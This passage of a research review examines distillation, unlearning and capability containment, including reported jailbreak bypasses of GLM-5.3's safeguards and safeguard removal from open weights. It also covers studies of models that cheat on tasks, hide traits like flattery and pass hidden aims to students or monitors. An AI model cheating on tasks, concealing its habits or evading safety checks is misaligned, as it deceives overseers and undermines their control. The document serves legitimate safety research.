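With suppression during training, the larger model needed about 20 times as much retraining to undo the protection as it did with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. The model's general ability fell only slightly, though it also got somewhat worse at biology. But an attacker could still undo the protection with 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the 20.6 billion tokens (about 20 per parameter) on which the model was trained.

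Maiwald and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. They trained protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Retraining reversed the loss, and cost between $47 and $79 for their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

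It isn't clear whether filtering will become more durable in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring the filtered skill took a larger share of the original training in bigger models, while Rathi and Radford found the opposite for language models. Neither group tested a model close to frontier size.

### Parts that a developer can remove

A developer can try to confine what a model learns from hazardous text to certain parameters and then delete them, instead of leaving the text out of training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one way to do this. The developer divides the parameters into a group to keep and a group to remove. When the model trains on hazardous text, only the removable group changes. When it trains on other text, the developer temporarily sets the removable group to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, the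 developer sets that group to zero permanently.

Localisation could handle unlabelled hazardous text better than filtering. If a filter misses a document, the whole model can learn from it. With localisation, as Rathi and Radford explain, the model could in principle learn from labelled examples where to store hazardous knowledge, and then store what it learns from unlabelled text there too.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and routers that send each token to a few of them. The method starts with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. Further training on hazardous text changes only the routers and a chosen set of experts, while training on general text hides those experts from the routers. This is meant to make the hazardous knowledge in the other experts fade, after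 which the developer can remove the chosen ones. But the layers shared by all experts stay frozen throughout, so any hazardous knowledge stored there might remain.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also tested localisation, using larger models than earlier work. Its models had 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised training, compared with at most 5 billion before. It put unwanted behaviour into small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, and left the pretrained model unchanged. Removing an adapter can therefore undo what the model learned in that later training, but not capabilities it already had.

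Maiwald and colleagues point out that localisation can produce two models from one training run. A developer could offer the complete model to trusted users and publish the weights of the reduced one.

### What a student can still learn

Researchers often use the same words, such as "unlearning" and "tamper resistance", for models in different conditions. A skill may be present but hard to move to another task, present but blocked, or absent because the model never learned it. These differences determine what a student model can learn from the original model's answers.

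| Condition of the skill | Example | What an attacker's retraining has to do | What a student can learn from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present but hard to move | SOPHON | Adapt the skill to a blocked task | The permitted skill, without the lock |
| Present but blocked | TAR, RMU | Remove the block | Little until someone removes the block |
| Never learned | *Deep Ignorance* | Teach the knowledge from new data | Nothing, unless the prompt supplies the knowledge |

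A model that scores 25% on a four-choice test might lack the knowledge being tested, or might have it but be blocked from using it. Retraining the model on unrelated text can help show which. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on general encyclopaedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of biological threats, while the filtered models didn't. The articles were unlikely to have taught so much specialist knowledge, so the circuit-broken models must have had most of it already.

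Locks that make a skill hard to move don't carry over to a distilled copy. A new network can learn the permitted skill of SOPHON's classifier by training on its answers, and that network should be as easy to adapt to other tasks as any similar one. But it won't have any useful features of the original that those answers don't pass on.

A block can survive distillation while it works, because the teacher's answers won't contain the skill. Some researchers deliberately distil blocked models to make the removal last. But an open-weight model also exposes its full probabilities, and a block that changes only the most likely answer could leave information about the skill in the others. Hinton and colleagues' student model learned to recognise the digit 3 from this kind of information. Anyone who removes the block can also publish the restored model's answers, and other people can train their models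 on those without removing the block themselves.

Only a skill the teacher never learned is safe from distillation, because the teacher's answers contain nothing to copy. If a copier prompts the teacher with documents that were missing from its training data, the teacher may write useful answers about them, but the copier could have trained the student on those documents directly.

This protection is available only for skills the developer is willing to do without. It may suit detailed knowledge of biological threats, which few customers need, but not programming or mathematical reasoning, which the developer wants to sell. Localisation doesn't avoid this problem. A developer can remove a skill from the weights it publishes, but if it sells access to the complete model, copiers can still train on that model's answers. The developer then has to rely on account controls and altered outputs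 to stop them.

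## Does resistance to copying help contain dangerous capabilities?

Containment means keeping a dangerous capability within systems whose owners supervise their use. The case for resisting distillation as a means of containment has five premises:

1. Only a few supervised models have the dangerous skill.
2. Distillation is a main way for the skill to reach other models.
3. Safeguards don't travel with the skill.
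4. Defences slow the copying appreciably.
5. People use the extra time well.

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks, because several organisations have tested how well models can find software flaws and build exploits, the programs that use those flaws to break in. This evidence suggests that resistance to distillation can delay the spread of these skills, though probably by months rather than years. The delay may be much shorter if copiers can distil from a less protected model instead.

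### Is the skill still rare?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits by itself. The company gave the model only to trusted organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in critical software before attackers had similar models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest increases in cyber ability since it began testing.

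Open-weight models soon caught up with part of this ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On another measure, it was closer to Opus 4.5 from the previous November, so the lag was four to seven months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also compared the model's cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6.

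In the post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete exploits. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner stress in their joint report that this finding came only five months after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release.

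GLM-5.3 was further behind in other results. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Zhipu's own figures, in which the model slightly beat the newer Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities (84.5% against 83.8%) but did much worse at building exploits (54.4% against 78.0%). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

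Containment can't work for a skill that an open-weight model already has, because people may have saved the weights. It can only protect the advantage that closed models still have, such as Mythos 5's greater ability to build exploits, and any dangerous skills that future models acquire.

People can misuse supervised models too. Anthropic's September report describes Russian spies and data thieves who used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. But Anthropic could at least notice these people, ban them again and warn others, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do once someone runs a copy on their own computers.

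### Is distillation a main way for the skill to spread?

Zhipu provides the most direct example of a deliberate attempt to copy a dangerous skill. According to Anthropic, before the release of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers used public records of software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a prepared system. They then collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

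Anthropic says its own research shows that distilling a frontier model can help a student model achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning ability, which affects performance on nearly every task.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the attack is

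0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If training on mathematics and ordinary programming teaches the model to check its work, and it then gets each step right 98% of the time, the chance becomes

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

The model makes better use of the facts about hacking it already had, but it hasn't learned any new ones. A student that lacked the necessary facts would presumably gain less. Anthropic didn't publish scores with its finding, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

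If the finding is right, however, followers can also get the skill in other ways. A company could improve its model's general reasoning through its own reinforcement learning, or by distilling an open-weight model that anyone may use. According to eWeek, Zhipu says GLM-5.3's cyber abilities emerged during post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Distillation may still have contributed, because companies often use distilled traces in post-training, but Zhipu's account makes it hard to say how much of the skill came from American models.

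In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who leads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, says distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow American ones so quickly. She credits those companies with real innovation and also lists other leaks. In 2023, an attacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a court convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential information, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which sells training data to leading American AI companies.

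None of these thefts gave the thief a finished frontier model. A theft of weights would be worse than any distillation campaign, because the thief would have an exact copy. Toner therefore warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could be counterproductive if it diverts attention from other threats. The argument for containment can still hold, since it only requires distillation to be one of the main ways that dangerous capabilities spread. It would fail if a company protected its model's answers but left the weights easy to steal.

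### Do safeguards travel with the skill?

Independent tests of Chinese open-weight models have found weak safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. CAISI was less critical, calling GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

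The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software but complied when asked again. The most detailed figures for GLM-5.3 come from Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards in place.

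According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to finish safety checks. But screening and monitoring work only on a service that Zhipu runs. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner estimate that someone with the weights could remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computation.

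These tests don't show that distillation caused the weakness, because Zhipu still chose how much safety training to give its models. A researcher could isolate the effect of distillation by training two copies of the same base model to similar skill, only one of them on a frontier model's answers, and then giving both the same safety training. None of these tests made that comparison.

For containment, though, the cause may not matter much. If a company usually releases its models with weak safeguards, helping it reach a dangerous skill sooner makes the skill available to attackers sooner. This is an argument against letting that company copy the skill. It would be much weaker against a company that offered its distilled copy only through a well-supervised service.

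### How much time can a defence buy?

Defences make copying harder. Anthropic reports far fewer signs of successful extraction since it introduced its latest controls, and Zhipu gave up on copying one of Anthropic's models. But copiers have adapted to earlier measures. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but Anthropic says the company built a larger campaign from the few that worked.

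Even a very strong defence can buy only a limited amount of time. Suppose a follower would need Tᵢ months to reach a capability alone and T_d months with copying, where T_d is shorter. A defence multiplies the copying time by k. The follower can then choose whichever route is faster, so it reaches the capability after

min(Tᵢ, k · T_d) months

Without the defence it would have taken T_d months. The delay is therefore

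min(Tᵢ, k · T_d) − T_d

Since the first term can't exceed Tᵢ, the delay is never more than Tᵢ − T_d. As an illustration, let Tᵢ be 9 and T_d be 4:

| k | Time with copying | Time alone | Follower's best time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 4 months | 9 months | 4 months | 0 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 9 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 2.25 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months | 5 months |
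| 3 | 12 months | 9 months | 9 months | 5 months |

At k = 1.5, the follower still copies and arrives two months later. At k = 3, copying would take a year, so the follower does the work itself and arrives five months later. Raising k above 2.25 adds no further delay, because the follower has already stopped copying.

A defence can greatly cut the data that copiers collect without making k large. Suppose the follower spends one of the four months collecting data and the other three training and testing its model. A defence that makes collection three times slower adds two months, which raises the total from four to six, so k is only 1.5. For k to reach 3, collection would have to take nine months instead of one.

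The follower may also have another teacher. If it could reach the same capability in five months by copying a less protected model, the delay becomes

min(9, 12, 5) − 4 = 1 month

even though the defence on the first model has k = 3.

The formula assumes the follower picks the fastest route from the start. A company that spends three months on a failed copying campaign before beginning nine months of its own work would arrive eight months late, so a defence can sometimes delay a follower by more than the limit. Followers could reduce the risk of losing time this way by pursuing both routes at once.

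Nobody can observe Tᵢ directly for companies that copy, and it may change. Epoch AI notes that companies with little computing power try to compensate by using it more efficiently. If better methods reduced Tᵢ from nine months to six while T_d stayed at four, the longest delay that any defence could add would fall from five months to two.

### What do the Fable and Mythos cases favour?

Companies can try to contain a dangerous skill by resisting distillation in general, by blocking particular subjects or by restricting who can use the model. The evidence from Anthropic's models supports each to a different degree, although people sometimes cite all of it in favour of resisting distillation.

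Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic says its strengthened cyber safeguards degraded these attempts until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

This case mainly supports safeguards on particular subjects. A filter that blocks requests for exploits protects against both criminals and copiers, without having to identify which of them sent the request. But Zhipu could still get what it wanted elsewhere, so the case also shows why a company should protect its older models and why its competitors' safeguards matter. Anthropic doesn't say how long the switch delayed Zhipu or whether Zhipu learned less from the other models.

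Safeguards that block dangerous subjects wouldn't stop general reasoning from spreading. If a copier asks for solutions to a million mathematics and programming problems, a cyber filter should block almost none of them, yet the student model may become better at cyberattacks. Only protecting the reasoning itself or limiting access to the whole model could prevent this. Anthropic's finding about general reasoning is therefore the best reason to resist distillation as well as block dangerous subjects. It is also a reason to ask Anthropic for the scores, because a small effect might not justify the drawbacks of resisting distillation.

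The restricted models seem to have been the best protected against copying. Anthropic says it hasn't observed any attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. A copier can't easily hide among a few vetted organisations, and may not be able to get an account at all. However, attempts could have gone unnoticed, or copiers may have been satisfied with the models they could already use.

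Keeping copiers away from Mythos Preview also didn't prevent similar abilities from appearing elsewhere. Within about five months, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, apparently without any answers from a Mythos model. Zhipu had learned from other American models and done its own training. An unrestricted Mythos Preview might have helped Zhipu reach that point sooner, but nobody knows by how much.

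The case for restricting access to particular skills is stronger in biology. Anthropic's classifier blocked the high-risk virus research it was designed to catch, and one researcher working on bird flu got help only from much weaker Claude models. But other researchers used Claude to study toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, and the classifier mostly let them proceed. In such cases, the text of a request doesn't reveal what the person intends. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to provide frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

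Restricted access limits legitimate users too. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to how Anthropic released Mythos, arguing that advanced defensive tools should also be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams. Zhipu benefits commercially from this argument, but the argument has some merit because attackers can target organisations that never get into a trusted programme. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's capabilities can help defenders.

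### What could people do with the time?

Zico Kolter, who developed antidistillation sampling with Savani and colleagues, argued in an April 2025 talk that closed models should stay ahead of open ones for at least a while, so that people can understand what the closed models can do. He said he would rather not live in a world where anyone could easily clone each new closed model. He presented the method as an interesting start and stressed that it wasn't yet practical.

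In the same year, Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that people should use such periods to prepare for the skill's arrival. Toner calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this buffer, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

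Her argument starts from the observation that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. If a skill cost $100 million to reproduce at first, and the cost fell by two-thirds each year, it would cost about $11 million after two years and about $1.2 million after four. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the number of people who could build such a model would keep growing.

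Someone who wants to launch a cyberattack needs only a good enough model, not the best one. Governments would have to watch more and more people and computers to prevent that fixed level of skill from ever spreading. Toner thinks this would damage freedom and still fail. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that, for AI development in general, limiting which systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper proposes adaptation as a complement to such limits.

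Kolter and Toner disagree less than this might suggest. Toner supports limited measures that delay wide availability, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while, but she objects to making permanent restriction the goal. Resistance to distillation fits her approach if the aim is to gain time.

Defenders can also gain time by forecasting better. If a skill spreads four months after a closed model first has it, and testers can predict it two months before that model exists, defenders have six months to prepare. The k = 1.5 defence in the illustration would give them the same amount of time with no advance warning, and copiers can't get around a forecast. Toner recommends both measures.

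Project Glasswing is good evidence that defenders can use a lead of a few months. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. However, we can't tell from that number how many flaws they repaired, or how many organisations had installed the repairs by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

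Many organisations may not be ready even for older capabilities. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If ordinary open models are enough to break into a bank, delaying attackers' access to the best models by a few months won't protect the bank unless it also improves its security.

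The value of a delay also depends on the type of danger. A software company can often release a fix in days or weeks, so two to five extra months could help substantially. For biological threats, Toner suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Some of these would take years. A delay of a few months could help people begin this work, but to finish in time they would have to start long before a dangerous model appeared.

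Toner limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. She also accepts that adaptation might fail if AI advances very quickly or if critical organisations are too hard to reform. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave society less time to adapt even without further copying.

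## When is a transferable skill safer than a locked one?

Developers can use the transfer of skills between models, which the argument for delay treats as a danger, to leave something unwanted behind. They do this by training a new model on an old one's useful outputs. This has worked in experiments with small models, although the new model can sometimes pick up traits that aren't visible in its training data.

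### Leaving a capability behind

A little retraining can undo the effects of unlearning methods such as RMU. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) showed that distilling the model after unlearning makes the removal last longer.

Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so its weights must have kept some of the skill that its outputs no longer showed. A new model that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

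A developer who wants to remove a capability usually has no such ignorant model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore made an imperfect substitute:

1. They suppressed the capability with a short round of training. Their most successful method made every next token about equally likely on unwanted text while preserving normal predictions elsewhere.
2. They gave a student of the same design random weights and trained it to match the suppressed model's probabilities on the original training text.
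3. They tried to restore the capability with 500 steps of retraining at each of ten learning rates, and judged the student by the most successful attempt.

A second task was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Suppression cut accuracy on the unwanted operations from 87% to 1%, and on the others from 88% to 80%. For both Korean and arithmetic, the distilled students relearned the removed skill much more slowly than models that had only undergone suppression, and some were nearly as resistant as models trained on filtered data. RMU gave the weakest result, leaving 7% accuracy on the unwanted operations and only 62% on the others. Suppression has to work well before distillation, because a student can copy any skill still visible in its teacher's outputs.

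Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the original weight to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking without noise can also work. Raising α made the capability harder to restore but required more distillation.

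At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on filtered data, took 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *distillation robustifies unlearning* objected that the suppressed model acts much like a filter, and that a developer could probably build a filter that needs less computation. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for biological threats did take little computation to run. UNDO's advantage is therefore clearest when unwanted text is hard to label, or when the developer already plans to distil the model so that it takes less computation to run. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers calls distillation "an excellent opportunity for a safety intervention".

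The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a 2-billion-parameter model and tested it on questions that stand in for hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Retraining restored the knowledge more slowly, but the model's general knowledge score fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. Their attacks were also fairly short. In the language task, the attacker retrained on about 8 million tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood retraining on 305 million.

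### Small models that watch larger ones

A developer can also use distillation to make a safety monitor that is cheaper to run. *HarmAug* (2024) trains a small model on labelled examples and on a larger model's estimates of how likely a prompt and its answer are to be harmful. The small model checks each answer faster and uses less memory and computation. Developers have to update monitors regularly as people find new ways around safeguards, and a small model is cheaper to retrain.

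*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests monitors that read a model's internal activations. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the answers of six models, and small probes learn to predict those labels from the activations. The method describes each model's activations relative to a shared set of anchors, so a probe trained on one model family can work on another. Most of the models rarely gave unsafe answers, so the probes had few examples of them to learn from. The probes may also learn Llama Guard's mistakes.

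*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models distilled to copy a teacher model's refusals became less safe. It cites related work in which learning from the teacher's probabilities weakened safety about 50% more than learning from its text. Developers therefore have to test a distilled model's safety rather than assume it matches the teacher's.

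When a model may be hiding bad aims, developers could use a weaker, trusted model to monitor it, but the weaker model may lack the skills to interpret the stronger one's behavior. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, argue that distilling the stronger model's skills into the weaker one would narrow this gap. They haven't tested the resulting models as monitors, and they warn that a monitor would be particularly dangerous if it had inherited the stronger model's aims without anyone noticing.

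### Moving a skill out of an untrustworthy model

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes how a developer might preserve the skills of a model it no longer trusts. Suppose reinforcement learning made a model very capable but also taught it to cheat on its tasks. The developer could collect the model's solutions, discard those that involve cheating, and train the original base model on the rest. The developer couldn't be this selective during the reinforcement learning, because the model needed that training to become capable. Once a capable model exists, it can produce examples of almost any kind, and another model can learn from them with little compute.

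Redwood Research argues for this without presenting an experiment, and lists several ways it could fail. The filter might miss subtle sabotage. The student might develop the same internal structure as its teacher even if every example is harmless. Or the original cause of the problem might remain, for instance if training any sufficiently capable model tends to produce hidden aims.

Prasanna and colleagues tested part of the idea. They told a Qwen model with strong mathematical skills to love a particular animal, as a harmless stand-in for bad aims. They then trained a Llama model on its answers to competition problems and ordinary chat questions, after removing every answer that seemed to refer to the animal. The Llama model still picked up the preference, naming the animal 34% of the time. The researchers tried several ways to keep the mathematics and lose the preference:

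| Change to the training data | Accuracy in mathematics | Animal preference |
|---|---|---|
| None (16,000 examples, used once) | 77% | 34% |
| Reword the questions | 78% | 22% |
| Reword the answers, section by section | 73% | 11% |
| Reword each answer as a whole | 53% | 5% |
| Use 1,000 examples 16 times each | about the same as with no change | 2% |

Repeating a few examples worked best, perhaps because the student memorised particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern across many answers. Prasanna and colleagues aren't sure this is why, so they don't know whether the method would work for more complex traits. It also worked well to tell the student during training that it loved the animal, so that it would associate the preference with the instruction, and then remove the instruction. This worked only when the instruction named the trait precisely, and a developer can't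 name an aim it hasn't discovered.

### How hidden traits reach a student

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this kind of inheritance and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same original model and doesn't receive the instruction, but after training it is more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

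Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J describe how strongly each output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J · d. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

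η · Jᵀ · J · d

where η is the step size. Multiplying this change by d gives η‖J · d‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher overall, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs it trains on.

A toy model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number lists is a + 0.5b, and its preference for cats increases with b alone. If the teacher's a rises by 0.2 and its b by 0.4, its output on number lists rises by 0.4. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights and takes one training step to match this output, with a step size of 0.5, raises a by 0.2 and b by 0.1. Its preference for cats therefore rises slightly, although it trained only on number lists. The shared starting point matters because in a different model, where the output on number lists is a − 0.5b, correcting the same difference would lower b.

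The theorem covers only one small step, and it doesn't guarantee that every trait will move in the teacher's direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may go elsewhere, especially once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined longer training in small digit-recognition networks. Each network had three extra outputs that didn't stand for any digit. The student trained only on these, using pictures of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits on average. On most steps, its training pushed it very slightly towards recognising digits. Removing that part of each step cut accuracy to 10%, the level of chance.

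Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is in language models. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters, rather than all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it when they trained all the weights of a small model. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the surrounding text. One student named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but 13% of the time with no prompt.

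Tang and colleagues also found that teacher and student don't need a shared starting point, though it helps a great deal. When both came from the same model, 97% of students named the animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the teacher's preference acts like a fixed shift in its internal activations, and that the student learns a similar shift. Transfer between different models would then be weaker because they represent the same idea in different directions.

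Students can also inherit worse traits than animal preferences, which are much simpler than the aims that worry safety researchers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour transfers even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores its tokens. This inheritance endangers a rescued skill, but it can also help expose a dishonest teacher. Prasanna and colleagues distilled 14 models that had secret habits, such as flattering users, and were trained not to admit them. The students learned from ordinary chat answers and shared their teachers' base model. Under the most direct questioning, the students admitted the habits 65% of the time at their best checkpoints, compared with 22% for the teachers. Students from a smaller Llama model admitted them only 18% of the time.

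A behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger may be easier to leave out during distillation. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found simple triggers of this kind didn't pass to students that never saw them. In the paper's own tests, 5% of the training prompts contained the trigger. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the three kinds of student learned the behaviour from those examples about as well without a teacher as with one.

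These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' success, because their most resistant students started from random weights and so shared little with their teachers. But distilling into random weights also takes the most compute. Redwood Research's plan to train the untrustworthy model's own base model takes less, but hidden traits transfer most easily under those conditions. A developer could check for hidden traits by training several copies of the base model on different kinds of answers from the same teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for them in the weight changes that such copies share, since the skills the copies learn differ between datasets.

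### Who is blocked?

All these uses require someone to move skills freely between models. Making skills hard to copy conflicts with this only if the defence blocks the people who need to move them. A company that hides reasoning traces from its customers can still read the traces and distil its own models. But a lock in the weights affects anyone who has only the locked version, including the company itself if it hasn't kept an unlocked copy.

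If a model has a lock like SOPHON's, its owner can still transfer its skills by training a new model on its answers. A defence like DOGe's, which makes the original model produce misleading reasoning, would obstruct that unless the owner had kept the original last layer. An owner that might later need to transfer a model's skills should therefore store an unlocked copy, though that copy would also need protection from theft.

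Suppose the owner goes out of business while a hospital still depends on its model. Defences on the public interface don't affect a successor that receives the weights, but if the hospital has only an account with a hosting service, they hinder it as they would anyone else trying to copy the skill. An intruder who takes control of the owner's systems can distil the model as freely as the owner could, and a lock would do little to stop them from using the skill as it is. The owner would need good security to prevent such a takeover, and an older copy stored elsewhere to recover from it.

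An outside safety team starts in the same position as someone trying to copy a model's skills, but the owner can make an exception for the team. Prasanna and colleagues exposed the teachers' secret habits by training students on the teachers' 20 most likely tokens at each position, and their best students shared the teachers' base model. A safety team might need both the token probabilities and the base model, and if the model is closed, the owner would have to supply them. The owner can grant access to probabilities by changing account settings, but to get the team around a lock, it would have to share unlocked weights.

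In an open-weight release, a lock hinders someone adapting the model into a monitor as much as someone adapting it for an attack. Lee and colleagues' method is more selective because the developer can keep the complete model private and publish only a distilled copy without the dangerous capability. People could then freely adapt the remaining skills, while an attacker would have to teach the model the missing one.

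## What does resistance cost open research?

Academic groups often train small models on a larger model's answers, using much the same methods as the companies accused of unauthorised distillation. Efforts to stop copying therefore affect these groups too. Nobody appears to have measured how much research those efforts have prevented. The most visible problems for researchers are terms of use that forbid some projects, uncertainty about which ones, and reliance on Chinese models as teachers.

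### What researchers do with a teacher's answers

In early 2023, academics had no freely available model close to OpenAI's best. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) described a cheap substitute in *Alpaca*. They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Training Meta's LLaMA 7B on these examples took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the students on the project preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. That result probably overstates Alpaca's ability, since Gudibande and colleagues later found that raters often mistook a model's imitation of ChatGPT's style for ChatGPT's skill.

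OpenAI's terms prohibited using its model to develop competing ones, and Meta had licensed LLaMA only for non-commercial use. Taori and colleagues therefore restricted Alpaca to academic research. They also acknowledged that they hadn't designed adequate safety measures, and later took down a public demo partly because its content filters were inadequate. But they published the data, arguing that the method was so simple that releasing it added little risk.

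Some of the best-known recent datasets use open-weight teachers instead. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) studied how to choose training data for reasoning models and, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), settled on its recipe after more than 1,000 controlled experiments. Its dataset contains 1.2 million examples with reasoning traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) describes another dataset, with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Both teachers' licences allow this use. QwQ-32B's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict training on a model's outputs, and DeepSeek expressly permits distillation from R1.

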